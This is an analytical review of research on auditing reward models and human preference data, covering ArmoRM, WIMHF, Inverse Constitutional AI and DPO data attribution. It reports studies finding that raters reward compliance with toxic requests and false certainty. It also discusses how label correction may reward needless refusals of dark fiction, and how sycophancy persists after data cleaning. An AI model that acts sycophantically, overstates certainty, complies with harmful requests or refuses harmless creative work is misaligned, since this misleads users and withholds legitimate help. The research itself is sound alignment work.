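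*One Bias After Another* reports larger tests of five reward models, three of them newer Skywork models. On four sets of questions, all five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". The older Skywork model may differ from its successors, but two pairs are too few to establish that.

### What an analysis of the nineteen outputs would involve

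A better analysis of ArmoRM's reward wouldn't need the average direction. Because both answers in a pair get the same gating weights, the nineteen directions $w_k$ combine into one exact direction for a given prompt $x$,

$$w(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} c_k(x)\,w_k,$$

where $c_k(x)$ is the final coefficient of output $k$ after the verbosity correction. The lens and component attribution could use $w(x)$ for each pair.

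The library can also return the nineteen directions separately. Once it has stored the hidden states for an answer, multiplying them by each $w_k$ gives every block's contribution to every output with almost no extra computation. A single patched run also produces all nineteen scores, so patching can measure a block's effect on each one. If patching a block lowered the safety score and left the others unchanged, the network would seem to process safety partly separately from the other attributes. If all nineteen scores fell together, the block would more likely be involved in processing overall quality.

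The answers in each pair should differ in only one attribute, as RATE's rewrites are meant to, and should have the same length where possible so that patching reaches the last token. Each attribute would need at least dozens of pairs. The analysis would still have to check whether the safety score rises when an answer becomes safer, because tracing where a score comes from can't show that it measures the attribute it is named after.

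*do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt at that last check. It deserves caution because LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written with a language model's help. Some of its output names, such as "engagement" and "depth", are not among ArmoRM's nineteen, so only the results for the five HelpSteer attributes are reasonably easy to interpret.

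The test used pairs of HelpSteer2 answers whose human ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and at most 1 point on the others. The output named after that attribute ranked the two answers correctly in 95.0% of pairs for verbosity and 85.7% for complexity (with only 35 pairs), but in 67.1% for coherence, 67.0% for helpfulness and 64.5% for correctness. If these figures are right, the verbosity output tracks verbosity better than the single HelpSteer example suggested. On the helpfulness pairs, four other outputs did slightly better than the helpfulness output, at 71% to 72%. With 200 pairs this difference could be chance, but the helpfulness output was not clearly the best measure of helpfulness.

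### Moral, grammatical and economic value

If ArmoRM's outputs do overlap, the underlying language model may be the cause. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested in *Value Entanglement* whether language models keep different kinds of "good" separate. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Across the 68 sentences, people's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B.

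The models' moral ratings closely matched people's and hardly depended on grammar, but their grammar ratings depended on morality. Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages.

Ratings of economic value showed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues added irrelevant objects to the sentences, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked for ratings of economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and only 0.30 with the object's price. This result is less convincing because the researchers asked about the economic value of the sentence, not the object, and had no human ratings of economic value for comparison.

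An intervention suggests that the overlap plays a causal role. When Cho and colleagues reversed the morality direction in Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and the true prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Picking the best layer makes the improvement look larger, and removing the direction instead of reversing it had not worked reliably in their validation tests.

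The large closed models that Cho and colleagues tested distinguished morality from grammar, but several smaller open ones did not. Versions of three open models without preference training had the same overlap in their hidden states, so RLHF is not needed to produce it. A reward model built on such a language model could inherit the problem before its reward head is trained. Cho and colleagues did not test reward models, but their sentences would make a simple test for ArmoRM. Its coherence score should fall as grammatical errors accumulate and stay the same when only the morality of the action changes.

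## What's In My Human Feedback: finding the attributes that raters reward

A reward model can fit its training data accurately and still reward an attribute that nobody meant to reward, because the people who labelled the data preferred it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method for finding such attributes in the preference pairs themselves. WIMHF looks for differences between the two answers that recur across pairs, describes each difference in words, and estimates how well it predicts people's choices.

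A model can learn a preference for an attribute from a dataset only if the answers in the dataset differ on that attribute. Movva and colleagues call the attributes on which answers differ "measurable preferences" and those that predict the labels "expressed preferences." A developer can check the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

### From pairs of answers to described features

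An embedding model first turns each answer into a vector. WIMHF subtracts one answer's vector from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This autoencoder has only 32 features, compared with 65,536 in SARM's, and about four are active for any pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of some property and negative when answer B does.

GPT-5 writes a short description of a feature after reading five pairs with high values for it. Unlike SARM's developers, Movva and colleagues then test the description on new pairs. GPT-5 mini marks which answer in each of 300 pairs better fits the description, and the researchers keep the description if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

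A description can pass this test while accounting for only 3% of the variation in its feature, because a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. The average correlation was 0.33. Some of the gap between that and a perfect correlation is unavoidable, because GPT-5 mini can only answer "A", "B" or "neither". Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

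The sparse features were still much easier to describe than principal components of the same vectors. On average, 19.6 of 32 sparse features passed the test, compared with 4.9 of 32 components. This strengthens the doubt that the principal components in Decomposed Reward Models match attributes people would name.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates each feature's effect on the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_k z_k + \gamma\,\ell)$$

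Here $z_k$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps the effect of longer answers from being attributed to the feature. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, which is how much an answer's predicted chance of winning rises when it has more of the feature than the other answer rather than less.

### What the raters rewarded

"What's In My Human Feedback" applies its method, WIMHF, to seven public datasets. It excludes questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings probably don't capture correctness, so the audit can't show how much raters value correct answers. The table gives some of the larger or more surprising effects. LMArena is a public website where people compare chatbots, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

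| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | −34 | 13% |
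| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The refusals with the highest feature values were mostly responses to toxic requests, and LMArena's users overwhelmingly chose the other answer. HH-RLHF's raters preferred the refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets gives the reward model conflicting signals. HH-RLHF's raters also penalized expressions of uncertainty. They may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their choices to sound certain all the time.

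The sustainability result shows how an accurate description can still mislead. About three quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In one pair, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommends renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Raters probably disliked this advice because it was irrelevant. The dataset's creators had asked one language model for four answers with diverse values, which may be why sustainability comes up in answers to unrelated questions. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

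A few features predict much of what people choose. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model (0.5 is guessing). They account for 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this share ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, where they leave most of what the reward model learns undescribed. An earlier workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what the embeddings can predict about preferences.

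Some of Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing, so the features can be checked against those explanations without relying on label prediction. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

### Reversing a thousand labels

To correct the preference against refusals, Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest values for that feature. They trained one 3B reward model on the original data and another on the corrected data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other categories stayed within the margin of error.

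This is a large effect for so few labels, but the corrected model is still poor at safety. The Skywork reward model in SARM's comparison scored 94.2 in the same category. LMArena's data presumably contain many other unsafe choices, or too few good examples of refusals.

The correction may also reward needless refusals. In one published pair with a very high feature value, the user asked for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the scene, and the other declined because the request implied harmful acts. Reversing this label favours refusing to write dark fiction. Movva and colleagues don't report a separate test for refusals of harmless requests.

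Reversing the same 1,000 labels and recomputing LMArena's ratings moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112. A company that chooses between models by their LMArena rating is partly rewarding them for complying with toxic requests.

Named features also let a developer personalise one attribute without changing the others. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on the Community Alignment dataset. Movva and colleagues found a small one by fitting a personal weight only for paragraphs versus bulleted lists, the attribute on which raters disagreed most. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, while most prefer lists. With 16 conversations per person, AUC improved by about 1.1%. Fitting one weight takes much less data than fitting a whole direction, and a formatting weight doesn't adapt the model to a rater's political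 views.

### Inverse Constitutional AI: from labels to written principles

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), starts from the labels and looks for principles that would explain them. This reverses Constitutional AI, which trains a model using judgements that a language model makes from written principles. In the inverse method, a language model reads a pair of answers and its label, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair in the dataset, voting for the first answer, the second or neither. Each principle's score is the number of votes that agree with the labels minus the number that disagree, and the highest-scoring principles form the final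 list.

A good list of principles should let a language model reproduce the raters' labels. On AlpacaEval's human preferences, GPT-4o did about as well with the inferred principles as without them, because its own choices already matched most of the raters'. For a clearer test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label. GPT-4o alone then matched 27% of the labels. With principles inferred from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on new pairs.

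What's In My Human Feedback also uses the method to look for biases. A principle favouring answers in numbered lists applied to only 12.2% of AlpacaEval pairs, but matched the raters' choice in 73.4% of those. Another principle favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched the raters' choice in 57.1% of LMArena pairs, but the language model labelled it relevant to 97.1% of them. An overly long answer can't appear in nearly every pair, so the model was probably picking the longer answer. The result shows a mild preference for length, which is less worrying than a preference for padding.

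Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can fit the labels without being the reason for anyone's choice, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well, an ambiguity similar to the one in a reward model's axes. They rightly add that an undesirable principle that fits the data still deserves attention, because a model can learn it even if no rater had it in mind.

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest attributes on each dataset. After controlling for the other attributes and for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 attributes significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena raters' preference for unsafe answers. But on a safety dataset from Peking University, when both sets of attributes were in one regression,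 8 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant and 4 of WIMHF's, so using both methods would be sensible.

### From Weights to Words: letting people correct the model

An auditor who sees only labels has to guess why somebody made a choice. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead ask the person, by stating what a preference model would infer from each choice and letting the person edit that statement.

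The method names the dimensions before finding directions to match them, the reverse of WIMHF's order. A language model reads 100 pairs of options, such as films, and gives five reasons for choosing each option. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and describes the low and high ends of each. For example, "action intensity" runs from minimal physical conflict to frequent, fast-paced conflict. The language model then compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns those comparisons into scores. For each dimension $k$, a linear regression finds the direction $v_k$ in the embedding space that best predicts the scores.

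Each choice then reduces to a short vector $u_t$, whose entries give the chosen option's lead over the other option along each direction. The person's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$-\sum_t \log\sigma(\theta \cdot u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, which comes from the person's edits.

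After each choice, the person sees statements about the three dimensions on which the options differed most, such as "You love action intensity". In one version, people confirm or remove each statement. In the other, they pick one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". If "love" counts as 1.2 and "are indifferent to" as 0, someone who rates action intensity after three different choices, picking "love" once and "are indifferent to" twice, gets an average $\bar\theta$ of 0.4 before rescaling. An edit therefore influences the weight but does not fully determine it, whereas a developer who edits SARM sets a feature's weight exactly.

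Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in accuracy at predicting a choice left out of the fitting.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, against ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing statements, against no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
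| Choosing a level, against no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the same number of principal components, so using names did not reduce accuracy. The benefit of editing is less certain. The figures in the table use values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that the researchers tuned after the study on other participants. With the settings used during the study, editing improved accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant.

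In every condition, people preferred the profiles that included their edits, even where editing did not make film predictions more accurate. They may have preferred them just because they recognised their own corrections, so a person's approval of their own profile is weak evidence that a preference model has become more accurate.

Editing also did better in simulations with 50 artificial participants per condition, with gains of 1.2 to 5.7 points. But the artificial participants' preferences depended only on the ten named dimensions, so the simulations could not show whether a dimension was missing.

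The method has not had a comparable test on chatbot answers, although Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted 15 dimensions for them, including conciseness, structure and depth. These dimensions capture only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and they overlap more. People can describe what they want from a film fairly easily, but may find it harder to say why one explanation of a tax rule is better than another.

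### A reward model with four explicit features

Instead of discovering attributes, a developer can choose them in advance. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four measurements to a reward model's hidden state $h$: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses, and its similarity to the prompt. With these four numbers in a vector $f$, the reward is

$$r = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \text{interactions between } h \text{ and } f.$$

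On HH-RLHF, the best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84 and its accuracy from 72% to 83%. Of the attributes added alone, toxicity raised AUC the most, to 0.80, and refusal the least, to 0.76.

The size of the gain is surprising because each measurement differs little between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers, for example, are only about three words longer on average. Oprea and Bâra think the features work in combination, which is possible. But their refusal detector flags 72% to 73% of both preferred and rejected answers. That is far too many for a dataset full of ordinary requests for help, so "refusal" is probably the wrong name for what it detects.

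Even a perfectly measured feature would not explain the reward here, because the term $w \cdot h$ can also depend on the same attribute. For example, a model could give length a positive weight in $\phi$ but penalise it through $h$. Finding the total effect would require changing an answer's length and measuring how the reward changes, as RATE does.

### From a corrected reward to a better language model

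A useful audit involves finding an unwanted attribute, correcting the reward, and then showing that a language model trained on the corrected reward behaves better. None of these four studies reaches the last step.

| Study | Finds an unwanted attribute | Corrects the reward | Tests a language model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Yes, such as a preference for length | No | No |
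| Movva and colleagues | Yes, such as a preference for unsafe answers | Yes, by reversing labels | No |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | People identify mistaken inferences about themselves | Partly, for dilemmas and films | No |
| Oprea and Bâra | Only weak tendencies | No | No |

All four papers describe research on public datasets, and none describes an AI developer or outside auditor using its method. Meta advised on WIMHF, but the experiments took place at UC Berkeley. Shi and colleagues, who removed preference pairs using safety features, also went no further than producing a more accurate reward model. Gaebler and colleagues reached the third stage, since editing their named weights changed the fine-tuned language models' behavior.

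Other evidence about the third stage comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful behaviour to particular pairs. It measures how DPO changed the model's internal activations and ranks the training pairs by how closely they match that change. The top pairs were mostly harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, the same pattern that WIMHF found in LMArena. Reversing 30,000 labels and retraining reduced the behaviour by 78%. Reversing fewer labels worked less well than deleting the pairs. Movva and colleagues' correction could therefore plausibly make a language model safer too, though they reversed only 1,000 labels and DPO has no reward model to correct.

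*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, with 2,890 labels reversed and 974 faulty pairs deleted. The resulting model predicted preferences more accurately than models trained on the other versions of the dataset, but this doesn't show that its own answers were better.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) audits preference data earlier, when the labels are made. Its method chooses the better answer by applying explicit rules to stored attributes of the answers, and a program checks that no two rules that give different labels can apply to the same case. Every label comes with a record of the rule that produced it. The paper measures refusals after DPO training but describes these evaluations as exploratory.

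Sycophancy may be much harder to remove from the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same probe-based ranking to a model that had become more inclined to agree with users. Deleting 60,000 pairs did not reduce the behaviour, which suggests that many pairs each contribute a little. If so, reversing the labels of the most extreme examples would not help much either. Penalising sycophancy in the reward itself might work better, but this requires a dimension that measures it accurately.
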